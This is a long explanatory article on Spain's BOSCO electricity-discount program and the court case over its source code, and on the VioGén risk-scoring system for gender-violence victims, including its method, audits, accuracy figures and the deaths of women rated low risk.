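# Spain's government algorithms under Pedro Sánchez: BOSCO, VioGén and the dispute over transparency

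## Background: the right to public information and the program behind the electricity discount

BOSCO is a program of Spain's ministry for ecological transition that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. VioGén is an Interior Ministry system that records cases of gender violence and rates the risk to each victim, and the police protection she gets depends on that rating. Both systems predate the government of Pedro Sánchez, a Socialist who became prime minister in June 2018 after winning a no-confidence vote. VioGén has been running since 2007, and the secretary of state for energy put BOSCO into service with a resolution of 15 November 2017. Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for BOSCO's source code in September 2018, so every refusal to release it has come during Sánchez's time in office.

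Sánchez's time in office is nearly over. Right-wing parties won 186 of the 350 seats in Congress in the general election of 29 November 2026, according to El Español's *Resultados Elecciones generales 2026 en España, ganador en directo* (2026). De las Heras (2026), in *Sánchez accepts defeat without clarifying his future*, reported 115 seats for the Socialists and described Sánchez as interim prime minister. No successor had taken office by the end of November, though Monrosi (2026), in *Pedro Sánchez pierde el Gobierno y evita aclarar si dimitirá*, expected a coalition of the conservative People's Party and the far right.

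### The Transparency Act

The Spanish constitution provides for public access to administrative files and registers, except where access affects state security and defence, criminal investigations or personal privacy. Law 19/2013, the Transparency Act, turns this into a right that anybody can use without giving a reason. Someone who is refused or gets no answer can complain to the Transparency Council, an independent body, and then go to court.

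Article 13 defines public information as any content or document, in any format or medium, that a body covered by the Act holds and has produced or acquired in the course of its duties. Software fits that definition, and the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended Civio's case, treats this as beyond doubt.

Article 14 lists twelve interests that can justify limiting access, including national security, public security, intellectual property and the confidentiality of decision-making. An authority that invokes one of them must show that the limit is justified and proportionate to the interest it protects. It must also consider the circumstances of the case, especially whether a higher public or private interest favours disclosure. The Tribunal Supremo has read these limits strictly for years. In January 2021 it ruled that an authority cannot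 withhold every file of a certain type, such as extradition files, just because such files touch on foreign relations.

Article 15 sets separate rules for personal data. Under article 16, if a limit affects only part of the information, the authority must release the rest and tell the requester which part it has left out, unless the remainder would be distorted or meaningless. For a program, that could mean releasing the lines that test a discount applicant's income and withholding those that connect to the tax records.

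### Algorithm, source code and specification

An algorithm is a finite, ordered set of operations that solves a problem, and it can exist on paper. Source code is the same set of operations written in a programming language so that a computer can run it. A functional specification is a document in ordinary language that describes what the program is meant to do.

The difference matters because mistakes occur between one and the next. *The Paradox of Efficiency* (Valdivia 2022), an essay co-written with Civio's lawyer, gives an invented example in which a household qualifies for help if it has more than four people and an income under €15,000. The code would check that size is greater than 4 and income is less than 15,000. If a programmer reverses both comparison signs, the program gives the help to households of three or fewer people with more than €15,000 and rejects the families it was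 meant for, while the specification stays the same.

After a Transparency Council ruling in February 2019, Civio obtained BOSCO's functional analysis and a set of test cases, but not its code. The test cases list the situations an applicant may be in and how the program responds to each. Test cases are closer to the working program than a specification is, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

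BOSCO is a simple program by current standards. It applies fixed legal rules and does not learn from data, so the same application gets the same answer until someone changes the code, the legal amounts or the records it consults. Cabo (2020), writing as Civio's co-director in *Fighting for Algorithmic Transparency in Spain*, said this simplicity made BOSCO a good first case, because biases in machine-learning systems are much harder to untangle. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, concludes that BOSCO is not an AI system under the EU's AI Act. BOSCO's simplicity also helps critics, because the law fixes who is entitled to the discount and anyone with the applicant's papers can work out whether an answer is right.

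### From the application to the result

The discount applies only to the regulated electricity tariff, which eight companies, known as reference suppliers, are allowed to offer. A household applies to one of them with a form, identity documents, a certificate of residence and proof of family ties. Every member over 14 who has legal capacity must normally consent to the checks. If documents are missing, the supplier has 15 working days to ask for them. Once the application is complete, the supplier has five working days to enter the data in BOSCO.

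BOSCO then consults the databases the state has connected it to, including those of the tax agency and Social Security. Within another five working days, the supplier sees on its screen whether the applicant "meets" or "does not meet" the requirements for a vulnerable consumer, and likewise for a severely vulnerable one. The Tribunal Supremo likens this to a green or a red flag. A third message appears if the program could not carry out the check. The ministry designed the system so that electricity companies do not see certain personal details behind the result. The supplier cannot overrule the result and passes it on to the applicant.

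BOSCO gives the supplier a yes or no without reasons. Yet MITECO's *Preguntas frecuentes*, the ministry's page of answers for consumers, says a supplier must tell applicants why it has refused the discount or which requirements it could not verify. It is hard to see how a supplier can do this when it receives only a red flag. An applicant who disagrees can complain to the consumer services, which may ask for further documents and can oblige the supplier to grant the discount. Tahirí Moreno objects that applicants can complain after a refusal but get no hearing before it.

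Most applicants have to pass an income test. The limit is a multiple of the IPREM, an official index that Spanish law uses to set eligibility for benefits, here €8,400 a year. It can be written as

limit = €8,400 × (1.5 + 0.3a + 0.5m + s)

where *a* is the number of adults after the first and *m* the number of minors. The term *s* is 1 if anyone in the household has one of several special circumstances, and 0 otherwise. These circumstances include a recognised disability of at least 33%, single parenthood, serious dependency, reliance on electrically powered medical equipment, and being a victim of gender violence or terrorism. A household at or below half its limit counts as severely vulnerable. The amounts that MITECO gives for 2026 are these:

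| Household | Vulnerable | Severely vulnerable | Vulnerable, special circumstance | Severely vulnerable, special circumstance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | €12,600 | €6,300 | €21,000 | €10,500 |
| Two adults, one minor | €19,320 | €9,660 | €27,720 | €13,860 |
| Two adults, two minors | €23,520 | €11,760 | €31,920 | €15,960 |

Large families with a valid official certificate qualify without passing this test, as do households in which someone receives the minimum living income, a state benefit. Pensioners also qualify without it if every household member with an income draws a retirement or permanent disability pension at the legal minimum and has no more than €500 a year from other sources. All of these groups must still meet an income limit to count as severely vulnerable, which for a large family is €16,800. A decree-law of 20 March 2026 let more consumers apply, according to a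 summary by Madrid's city council (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2026).

The discount is currently 42.5% for vulnerable consumers and 57.5% for severely vulnerable ones, under an exceptional measure that runs until 31 December 2026. The Tribunal Supremo quotes the ordinary rates, 35% and 50%, which will return in January 2027 unless the measure is extended, as Qué!'s *Bono social eléctrico 2027* (2026) warned on 6 December. The discount applies to the whole fixed charge for contracted power, but to energy use only up to a yearly ceiling, which is 1,587 kWh for someone living alone. Until the end of 2026, suppliers also may not cut off customers who have the discount, so a household wrongly refused it can lose that protection as well as the money.

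### The errors Civio found

Civio discovered the errors while trying to help people apply for the discount. The procedure was so complicated, and information so scarce, that many eligible people did not apply. Civio therefore built a web tool with the CNMC, Spain's competition and markets regulator, that let people enter their circumstances and check whether they qualified. Thousands of people used the tool, which was in effect a second implementation of the same rules. Some reported that they qualified according to the tool but had been turned down in the official process. Cabo recalls dozens of calls from wrongly rejected applicants.

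The mismatch alone did not show whether BOSCO or Civio's program was wrong. Civio asked the ministry for documents, and Cabo writes that it found in the ones it eventually received that BOSCO was turning down eligible applications. Civio later described two errors in court: BOSCO refused the discount to widows, and it required large families to give a consent that the rules did not call for.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Civio or people close to it, and the Tribunal Supremo reports the two errors as the foundation's assertions. The court that first heard the case thought those assertions unfounded. In its view, the ministry's documents, which Civio had also used, showed how the system worked and that it worked correctly. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* lists the functional analysis and the use cases among the files the foundation has made public, so others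 can judge the claims.

Large families are entitled to the discount whatever they earn, and the supplier checks their income only if they want the higher rate for severely vulnerable consumers. The official application form, published in the state gazette in April 2018 (BOE, 2018), had a box for families who did not want that check, and stated that those who ticked it need not authorise anyone to look at their income. This was in all likelihood the consent that BOSCO required, so a family could fill in the form correctly and still be rejected for lacking a signature that the form said it did not need.

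A woman of 70 who lives alone on a widow's pension of €10,000 a year, with no other income, does not qualify for the discount as a pensioner. That route is open only to people with retirement or permanent disability pensions, the same two kinds named on the April 2018 form. She still qualifies as a vulnerable consumer because her income is below the 2026 limit of €12,600 for one person. On a monthly bill with €40 of charges that the discount covers, she saves €17.

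According to Civio, BOSCO refused widows the discount, so a woman in her position would have gone on paying the full €40. One guess is that the program rejected these widows for having the wrong kind of pension, without checking their income. It is more certain that, if the refusal was wrong, BOSCO misapplied the income rule, because a woman who lives alone, has no minimum living income and holds no large-family certificate can qualify only through her income.

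The number of people who lost the discount in this way is unknown. Tahirí Moreno writes of thousands but gives no source. Valdivia also mentions thousands, but these are the users of Civio's web tool, and only "some" of them reported a refusal that contradicted the tool's result. The evidence so far is a few dozen telephone calls, though the true number may well run into the thousands, given how many widows in Spain live on small pensions.

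### When the program cannot check

The state offered an explanation for at least some of these cases, which the first court adopted in December 2021. When the connected databases hold too little information about an applicant, BOSCO reports that it cannot calculate a result. The court reasoned that this is not a refusal, because the applicant is then asked for documents and the decision is based on those.

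The current rules contradict this. Article 6 of Order ETU/943/2017, the ministerial order that governs the procedure, provides that when the program reports that it cannot check, the supplier "will reject the application" and pass on the reason that the program returns. Applicants get a chance to supply missing papers before the supplier enters anything in BOSCO. MITECO also tells consumers that the discount applies only if the supplier can verify that they meet the requirements. A household that the program cannot check therefore gets no discount, but it can complain to the consumer services or apply again.

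It is less certain whether the court was already wrong in 2021. The Tribunal Supremo does not quote the original wording of article 6, because its version uses a ministry name that did not exist in 2017, and the consolidated order in the BOE (2017) includes amendments up to October 2022. The instruction to reject may have been there when Civio's callers applied, or the ministry may have added it later. Either way, the state's answer covers only applications that BOSCO could not process, and not those that the program wrongly marked as not meeting the requirements.

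The underlying disagreement is about who takes the decision. The first court held that an administrative body does, and that BOSCO is a tool it uses at one stage of the procedure. The Spanish data protection agency disagreed in a decision of 6 November 2024 (PS-00324-2023). According to the Tribunal Supremo's summary, the agency found that BOSCO is more than a lookup tool because it settles whether an applicant meets the legal requirements, which clearly affects people's rights. The agency therefore classed the result as an automated individual decision under article 22(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. The procedure supports the agency's view, since no official sees the application between the supplier entering the data and the flag appearing, and the supplier has to follow the flag.

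The label matters because people subject to such a decision have a right under the GDPR to meaningful information about the logic behind it. Tahirí Moreno cites a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible. The widow could use that right to learn why BOSCO had rejected her application. Civio, which had not applied for a discount and wanted to examine the program as a whole, had to rely on the Transparency Act.

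## Civio's court case for the BOSCO source code

On 17 September 2018, Civio used the government's transparency portal to ask the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of the tests comparing the program with its functional specification, the source code of the version then in use, and any other document explaining how the program worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal under Spanish law, and in November Civio complained to the Transparency Council.

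The ministry gave its reasons only then, and it opposed releasing anything. It argued that the specifications included security requirements, so disclosure would endanger national and public security. It said that code was neither "content" nor a "document" and so fell outside the Transparency Act. It also argued that disclosure would put personal data at risk and that anyone who obtained the program without a licence could copy it. The ministry added that it had considered a partial release and found it impossible.

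The Council rejected most of the ministry's arguments on 18 February 2019. The ministry had not explained how describing a program that checks discount applications could threaten security, and the Council pointed out that a program's structure contains no personal data. It gave the ministry ten working days to hand over everything except the code. It accepted the copyright argument for the code because international treaties and EU law protect programs in the same way as literary works. In the passages that the Tribunal Supremo quotes, the Council did not consider whether a public interest outweighed the copyright, although article 14 of the Act requires it to. Civio then sued over the code alone.

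### The state's case and the two defeats

The case went first to Central Administrative Court No. 8 in Madrid. The state's lawyers kept the copyright argument and also relied on several other limits in article 14, the most substantial being public security. Their main evidence was a December 2019 report by the industry ministry's deputy director general for information technology, whose unit runs BOSCO for the ministry for ecological transition.

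The report warned of "zero-day" flaws, which are software flaws that the makers have not yet discovered or fixed. Someone who has the source code can search it for one. The ministry's staff will probably not notice an attack that uses such a flaw, and their antivirus software will not detect it, so the intruder has plenty of time. BOSCO's database holds applicants' income, family and employment situation, any disability, and whether they are victims of gender violence or terrorism. An intruder could read or alter these data, try to get into the ministry's other databases, mine cryptocurrency on its computers or send fraudulent messages in its name. The National High Court later added that attackers might reach tax and Social Security records, impersonate authorised users or forge applicants' consent.

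Civio calls the state's technical arguments "bizarre". The cryptocurrency is a strange worry for a program that handles electricity discounts, but the main concern is serious. A woman who has left a violent partner has good reason to care how well the state protects a database that lists her as a victim.

A second report came from the National Cryptologic Centre, the state body that advises on the security of government systems. The Centre concluded that revealing source code objectively increases the severity of any application's vulnerabilities. It said the added risk may extend to national security, public security or the safety of citizens if the application handles sensitive government information.

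The state also argued that nobody needed the code to check a decision, because the conditions for the discount are in a published law and a royal decree, and BOSCO only applies them. An applicant who disagrees with a refusal does not have to prove that the program malfunctioned. She has to show that she meets the conditions, which she can do with her own papers, and a court can then decide whether the refusal was lawful. The widow with a pension of €10,000 could win this way without anyone reading the code.

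The judge accepted the state's case on 30 December 2021. In its closing submissions, Civio had asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that decides who is entitled to the discount. The judge refused to consider this request because it was not in Civio's original claim.

Civio appealed to the National High Court, which ruled against it on 30 April 2024 and ordered it to pay the costs. The court thought copyright alone was enough to withhold the code, since Spanish law expressly recognises public bodies' intellectual property in the programs they develop. It also held that Civio had failed to disprove the security risks, and noted that the foundation could have proposed its own evidence against the official report.

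### The Transparency Council changes its view

By the time of that second defeat, the Transparency Council no longer held the view that the National High Court upheld. The Tribunal Supremo cites two decisions as examples of the Council's new position, one of 16 January 2024, three and a half months before the High Court's judgment, and another of 24 September. The Council reasoned that public authorities increasingly use computer programs to decide, or help decide, whether people receive rights and benefits. In its view, the way such a program works is therefore decisive for the people affected, who need an explanation of it to hold the authorities to account and to guard against arbitrary or biased decisions.

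The Tribunal Supremo agreed in November 2024 to hear Civio's appeal. When the court invited the other side to respond in February 2025, the Council withdrew from the case. Civio has published the Council's notice among the case files under the heading "rectification". The state's lawyers continued to defend the refusal on the government's behalf, although the Council, the independent body responsible for it, no longer did.

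Civio conceded at the public hearing on 8 July 2025 that copyright applies to BOSCO. It also narrowed its fallback request to the part or line of code that produces the decision, so that it could check whether the code contained the conditions set by law. The judges deliberated until 9 September. Judgment 1119/2025, dated 11 September, annulled the Council's 2019 decision and ordered the state to give Civio the source code. It also relieved Civio of the costs of the earlier proceedings, because the legal question had been open to real doubt.

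### Copyright in a program the state wrote

The Tribunal Supremo agreed with the state that copyright covers BOSCO and its code, but the state still had to show that refusing access was proportionate. Copyright exists mainly to let creators recover their investment and to encourage them to keep creating. Those purposes matter much less when a public administration writes a program itself to comply with electricity-sector rules and uses it for a public task outside the market.

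The competing interest was in checking a program that decides which poor households get help with their electricity bills. The judges gave this interest priority and held that a "mere risk" of unauthorised use could not block access. They had good grounds, since probably few people would want to pirate a program that only tests eligibility for a Spanish electricity discount.

They added that the state could reduce any remaining risk by attaching conditions to access, such as a ban on distributing the code or using it for other purposes without permission, an explicit warning of liability, a signed commitment to limited use, and a duty of confidentiality.

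### A risk that all source code shares

The security argument was harder to answer because the Tribunal Supremo could not reopen the facts. The lower courts had found that access to the code creates vulnerabilities that attackers could use to reach personal data. The judges accepted this but disagreed with the lower courts' conclusion. The National High Court had breached article 14 by treating the existence of a risk as enough to refuse access, without weighing it against the reasons for disclosure.

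The judges then used the National Cryptologic Centre's report against the state. The Centre had written that disclosure makes the flaws of any application more serious. The judges reasoned that if a risk common to all source code justified a refusal, no authority would ever have to release any code, and the right to see it would be meaningless. An authority therefore has to show why releasing the particular program would be dangerous.

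The judges also pointed out that the code contains no applicants' data. Authorities can generally foresee the risks of disclosure and design their programs to withstand them. Openness may even improve security, because programmers have a reason to take more care when they expect outsiders to read their work, and independent readers may find flaws in time for them to be fixed. The judges considered this benefit no more certain than the danger. They noted that the Spanish state had published the code of its contact-tracing app, Radar COVID.

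The judges' final argument is the least convincing. They wrote that the state had not described the risks specifically enough, and that these would in any case affect only a narrow operation, which the state's own lawyers had called merely auxiliary. This exposes a contradiction in the state's case, which presented BOSCO both as a minor tool and as a way into the country's most sensitive records. But a minor program can still be connected to important databases. The lower courts had found that flaws in BOSCO might lead attackers to tax and Social Security data, and the judges did not explain why the danger would remain so limited.

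The strongest argument that the judgment goes too far concerns partial release, a more cautious option that Civio had requested as a fallback. Because the judges granted the full request, they did not have to decide whether the state should have offered a partial release.

### Why a specification is not enough

The judges rejected the idea that BOSCO is only a tool, because the supplier has to follow its result. Spanish law requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions, including automated ones. In an automated decision, those reasons are in the conditions written into the code. BOSCO does not give them to the applicant, who has no other way to get them. She can still complain, as the state said, but without knowing which condition the program marked as unmet.

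The state also argued that Civio already had the functional analysis and the test cases. The Tribunal Supremo held that a functional explanation from the authority that owns the program does not guarantee the transparency the public is due. Only the code makes it possible to check "exactly and in detail" whether the program's instructions follow the law, and to find errors such as a reversed comparison sign.

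Another reason was what the judges called the "multiplier effect" of errors in an automatic program. Suppose 1,000 widows apply for the discount and 50 officials share the applications equally. If one official misreads the rule on widows, 20 women get a wrong answer, and a colleague may well notice that similar cases are ending differently. A mistake in a program would give all 1,000 the wrong answer, with no differences between similar cases to reveal it.

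Individual complaints do not correct the program, which is the best reply to the state's claim that they are enough. A widow who complains and wins gets her own discount, but the program will refuse the next widow for the same reason. Many people will also assume that an official refusal is right and never complain. The judges added that no independent authority was checking such programs at the time, which made access to the code more important.

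### How far the judgment reaches

Civio won access to the code, but the Tribunal Supremo rejected its argument that BOSCO is exempt from copyright. Spanish copyright law does not protect laws, regulations, court rulings or the official acts of public bodies. Civio argued that BOSCO belongs in this group because it translates the legal conditions into a formula and so acts as the real regulation for each applicant. The court instead classed BOSCO as a tool for checking conditions set out in other texts. If the court had accepted Civio's argument, the state could not have claimed copyright in BOSCO or, by the same reasoning, in any other program that turns legal rules into decisions. Anyone who requests the code of such a program may now have to show, in each new case, that the interests in favour of disclosure outweigh those against it.

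The result in BOSCO's case depended on several facts that will often be different elsewhere. The state had written the program itself and gave only general evidence that disclosure would be dangerous. The program decided alone, without giving reasons, who qualified for a benefit meant for vulnerable people. A company that sells software to a ministry has a commercial interest in its code, which may deserve more protection than the state's. Where a program only advises an official, the official can explain the decision. The police can argue more concretely than an energy ministry that disclosure would help the wrong people.

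The requester's identity may also matter. The judges drew on *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary*, a 2016 ruling in which the European Court of Human Rights considered whether a requester acts as a public watchdog. They found that Civio does. The Spanish Act does not require requesters to be watchdogs, but a court can consider their purpose when it weighs the interests, so a competitor of the firm that wrote a program might be less likely to get access than a foundation.

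The judgment's general rule is that authorities that automate decisions must give citizens the information they need to understand how the system works, which "may require, on occasions," access to the source code. The judges declared only one specific right, Civio's right to the source code of BOSCO.

Civio has described the result more broadly. When the judgment came out, Civio wrote that it applied to "any, any algorithm or programme" of the public administrations that affects citizens. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard*, which introduces the English translation, says the court considers that any public algorithm affecting people's rights must be transparent. That is close to what the judges wrote, because they recognised a general duty to explain such algorithms. But an authority can sometimes fulfil this duty without releasing code, and Civio itself accepts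 that courts must weigh the specific risks in each case.

Civio also presents the judgment as a rejection of blanket claims of national security. The ministry had raised national security in 2018, and the Transparency Council dismissed the argument the following year. The Tribunal Supremo weighed public security, which is a separate limit in the Act. Its reasoning would also make a vague appeal to national security difficult, but the court has not yet had to apply it to a military or intelligence system.

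Those who want more openness can object to the conditions the judges suggested. If the ministry imposed confidentiality, Civio could look for errors in BOSCO but could not publish the code, and nobody else could verify its findings. The judges themselves had argued that a program becomes safer when a variety of independent people examine it, and review by a single foundation bound to secrecy is a poor substitute for that. However, the judges mentioned the conditions only as examples, and the order at the end of the judgment includes no conditions and no date for delivering the code.

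### Whether the state has complied

The ministry had still not delivered the code at the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment, according to Civio's management report for that year. One of Civio's aims for 2026 was to enforce the judgment and obtain both the code and the documentation.

That is the latest dated statement on compliance. It is not known whether the ministry released the code later in 2026, whether any release was complete or came with conditions, or whether BOSCO contains errors beyond the two that Civio described in court. An undated list of case documents on Civio's website includes the functional analysis and test cases but no source code.

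Such a delay would not be unusual. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings between 2015 and March 2025 that central government bodies had failed to carry out. The ministry had complied with the Council's 2019 order on BOSCO, but that order concerned documents it was less determined to withhold.

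## VioGén: rating the danger to women who report violence

VioGén estimates how likely a man is to attack the same woman again after she reports him. An applicant's own papers can show that a BOSCO decision was wrong, but nobody can check a VioGén rating on the day the woman makes her report. Even a later attack doesn't prove that a low rating was unreasonable, so the only way to judge the ratings is to compare many of them with what happened afterwards. The Interior Ministry has the data for that comparison and has shared little of it.

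### From the complaint to the risk level

VioGén covers violence by men against their current or former partners everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. A case usually begins when a woman goes to the police, though officers can also act on reports from relatives or witnesses, as Elia explains in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (2026).

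An officer interviews the woman and fills in a form called the VPR, from the Spanish for "police risk assessment". The officer marks each of its 35 indicators as present or absent, using the woman's answers, witnesses, documents and police databases. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) includes some of the questions. One is whether the aggression or threats have escalated in the last six months, and another is whether the woman has told the man that she intends to leave him.

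VioGén multiplies each indicator present by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk level. The officer can raise the level but cannot lower it. At the lowest level, a woman gets mainly follow-up calls. At higher levels, the police patrol near her home and track the man's movements, and at the extreme level they guard her round the clock. The police also send the form and the rating to the court. Only a judge can issue a restraining order, and judges may take the rating into account.

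The police reassess each active case with a second form, the VPER, which measures how the risk has changed. A new incident brings the reassessment forward. After a reported breach of a restraining order, the police must carry out a new VPR, according to a government answer to the Congreso de los Diputados. The case figures in the table are the ministry's for 31 October 2026, from Elia. The deadlines are those in the 2019 protocol, as summarised by the Valencia academics Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues.

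| Risk level | Reassessment within | Active cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 days | 89,541 | 83.7% |
| Medium | 30 days | 16,405 | 15.3% |
| High | 7 days | 1,026 | 0.96% |
| Extreme | 72 hours | 20 | 0.02% |

Until 2025 there was a fifth level, "not appreciated", below low. It disappeared with the move to VioGén 2, as the trade union CCOO noted. The ministry introduced the new platform in October 2024 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), which contains the accompanying rules, took effect on 30 June 2025. It merges six earlier instructions and sets out procedures for difficult cases, such as men with several victims. The platform also has better links to other institutions and their databases. The form still had 35 indicators in September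 2026 (Baena, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*, 2026).

### The statistics behind the score

The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* describes VioGén as an actuarial model, which uses weights derived from past cases, much as an insurer does when it prices a policy. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, explains how one of VioGén's designers built version 4 of the form, the predecessor of the 2019 version.

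The designer took 3,907 cases from the last months of 2015, followed them until the end of April 2016, and used 60% of them to build the model and the rest to test it. For each indicator, he calculated how much higher the odds of a new attack were when it was present. He then doubled the weights of most indicators that experts considered critical, such as death threats and the use of weapons.

In version 4, a total of up to 9.353 points meant "not appreciated", up to 21.886 low, up to 34.715 medium, up to 45.284 high, and anything above that extreme. A woman with 21 points was rated low risk. One more one-point indicator would have made her case medium and halved the time to her next reassessment.

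The designer chose these thresholds so that few dangerous cases would fall into the bottom level, most serious ones would come out at medium or above, and the number of cases at each level would match the resources available. The thresholds are fixed numbers, so a budget cut does not change the next woman's score. Eticas therefore goes too far when it concludes that the system gives only as many extreme ratings as the state can afford. But a woman with a low rating has no way of knowing that it partly reflects how many other women the police have to protect.

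In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, the H-scale, because the weights that predict another assault do not predict killings well. The strongest of its 13 indicators is a threat of suicide, which multiplies the odds of a killing by about eight. If the result is high, VioGén can automatically raise the risk level and mark the case "of special relevance", which alerts the judge and the prosecutor.

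Martínez Garay and colleagues say the 2019 versions of the VPR and the VPER were built with classical statistics, without artificial intelligence. Officials told The New York Times in 2024 that they were exploring a version that could learn from data on its own.

### The audit from outside

Eticas first approached the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament intervened. It offered to audit VioGén from the inside, confidentially and for free. Eticas says officials received the idea well but did nothing about it. In 2021 it began an audit without the ministry's help, together with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived partner violence.

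The auditors tried to work out how the system behaves from public material and people's experience. They interviewed 31 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén between 2019 and 2021, surveyed seven lawyers and spoke to two representatives of the foundation. They also analysed judicial records of women killed by partners between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén. In 126 of those cases, the woman had previously reported the man.

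More than 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it in shock, soon after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. About a third never learned their risk level. Eticas found these women through the foundation's network and accepts that they do not represent everyone in VioGén. Their accounts still help explain how a form can be filled in badly, which leads to a bad score however good the weights are.

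The audit's best-known figure is that officers keep the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas took it from a 2014 doctoral thesis, but officials gave The New York Times the same figure ten years later. Eticas infers that VioGén is in practice an automated system. Officers may be deferring to the computer, but they may also agree because the rating usually looks right. The ministry could find out by checking whether women whose level officers raised later suffered more violence than others with the same score.

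Eticas also calculated that only one woman in seven who sought protection in 2021 received it. It counted women as protected if their risk was rated medium or higher. They made up 12.9% of active cases, which is closer to one in eight. By the same measure, the share was about one in six in October 2026. Women with lower ratings also get some attention from the police, but much less.

The finding about women without children is the weakest. Among the killed women who had reported their partners, 48 of 100 mothers had some form of court protection, compared with 6 of 21 women without children. The records show whether a judge granted a protection order but contain no risk scores, yet Eticas writes that VioGén systematically gave women without children lower scores. It counted every case without an order as a false negative, a term that normally means a case rated low risk in which serious violence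 follows. The numbers are also small. If four more of the women without children had received protection, the gap would have closed, and a standard significance test suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

Another limit is that the records include only women who died, so they cannot show how many women with the same answers survived, or how often a high rating was a false alarm. Nearly all the deaths happened before the H-scale existed, so they provide little evidence of how well it works.

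Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads the ministry's research on gender violence, made a similar objection when the BBC asked him about the audit: "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" That is a fair criticism of the results, but the ministry had withheld the data. He also feared that an external audit could endanger the women in the system and compromise its procedures, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Publishing case files could endanger them, as could publishing weights that a violent man could use to coach his partner. But that danger is a much weaker reason to refuse a confidential audit, which Eticas had offered.

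### What is public

More is public about VioGén's method than the ministry for ecological transition was first willing to release about BOSCO. The questions, the thresholds of version 4 and the 13 indicators of the H-scale are all known. The interior ministry also publishes monthly case counts, such as *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025). But López-Ossorio declined to disclose the exact formula of the later version, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020).

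Individual case records, with scores and outcomes but without names, would be more useful than the formula. The ministry has rarely let academics use its data, and it refused to tell The New York Times how VioGén had rated the women who were later killed. Most published tests of the system's accuracy come from people who helped build it.

### How accurate the ratings are

Those tests usually measure accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen woman who suffers a new attack has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who does not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect system 1. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2017 study by López-Ossorio's team that put VioGén between 0.658 and 0.8, which means the score orders about two-thirds to four-fifths of such pairs correctly. That is useful for deciding whom to visit first, but the score can easily be wrong about any one woman.

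The developers reported an AUC of 0.80 for the H-scale. It flagged 84% of the cases that ended in a killing and 40% of those that did not. They also reported that 19% of flagged cases were killings, which implies that killings made up about a tenth of their sample. López-Ossorio puts the chance that a woman will be killed after reporting at about one in 10,000. At that rate, and with the same accuracy, about one in 4,800 flagged cases would end in a killing.

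In October 2026 the scale flagged 14,037 cases as being of special relevance, or 13% of active cases, far below the 40% the study implies. The ministry may use a stricter cut-off, or its caseload may differ from the study's sample. With a stricter cut-off, the scale would also miss more than the 16% of killings it missed in the study. Outsiders cannot check either explanation without the case data.

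The ministry's main argument for VioGén is that repeat attacks have fallen since 2007 from 40% of cases to about 15%. VioGén probably contributed to the fall, since it makes the police follow up cases they might once have dropped. Nobody can say how much it contributed, because laws and policing changed over the same years and no government could ethically leave a comparison group of women unprotected. The figures also include only attacks the police hear about.

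That gap in the data may matter most for women born abroad. Martínez Garay and colleagues found them over-represented in VioGén, especially at the lower risk levels and in closed cases. The ministry says this is because they report fewer new attacks after the first complaint. The researchers suspect that these women suffer just as many new attacks but are less likely to go back to the police. If so, a model built on police records would underestimate their risk.

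As indirect evidence, they calculated that between 2015 and 2021 women born abroad were about five times as likely as women born in Spain to be killed after making a complaint. The comparison is per head of population, and women born abroad also suffer and report more violence, so part of the difference would exist even with perfect ratings. The difference is still hard to reconcile with the ministry's view that women born abroad face less danger after the first complaint.

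### Deaths after low ratings

Between 2007 and 2024, partners or former partners killed 990 women in Spain, 247 of whom the police had assessed with VioGén. The New York Times found the ratings of 98 women in judicial reports, and 55 were "negligible" (another translation of "not appreciated") or low. The ministry replied that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner.

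In February 2018 a psychologist in Castellón reported her husband to the police and gave them recordings of his threats. In one he said, "We will all end up dead and me in jail." He had also slapped their six-year-old daughter and smashed their two-year-old daughter's pushchair. VioGén rated the risk as low, and a judge refused to stop him from seeing the children, partly because of that rating. In September he killed both girls and then himself.

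The low rating estimated the danger to the mother. The form at that time did not assess the risk to children separately, so the judge was using the rating for a purpose it was not designed to serve. The ministry added an assessment of children in March 2019.

The courts have held the state liable for at least one VioGén rating, although critics worry that an algorithm lets the police escape responsibility. Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge denied her a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's clean record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and to protect her.

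### Judging a forecast of something rare

Partners or former partners had killed 47 women in 2026 by 23 November, according to the official count that Elia reports. Thirty-four of the women had made no earlier complaint. If VioGén had rated the other 13 as high or extreme risk, about 1.2% of the women at those levels would have died, based on the 1,046 cases there at the end of October. The true percentage would be lower, because more women pass through those levels in a year than are there on one day, and because the count of killings includes Catalonia and the Basque Country.

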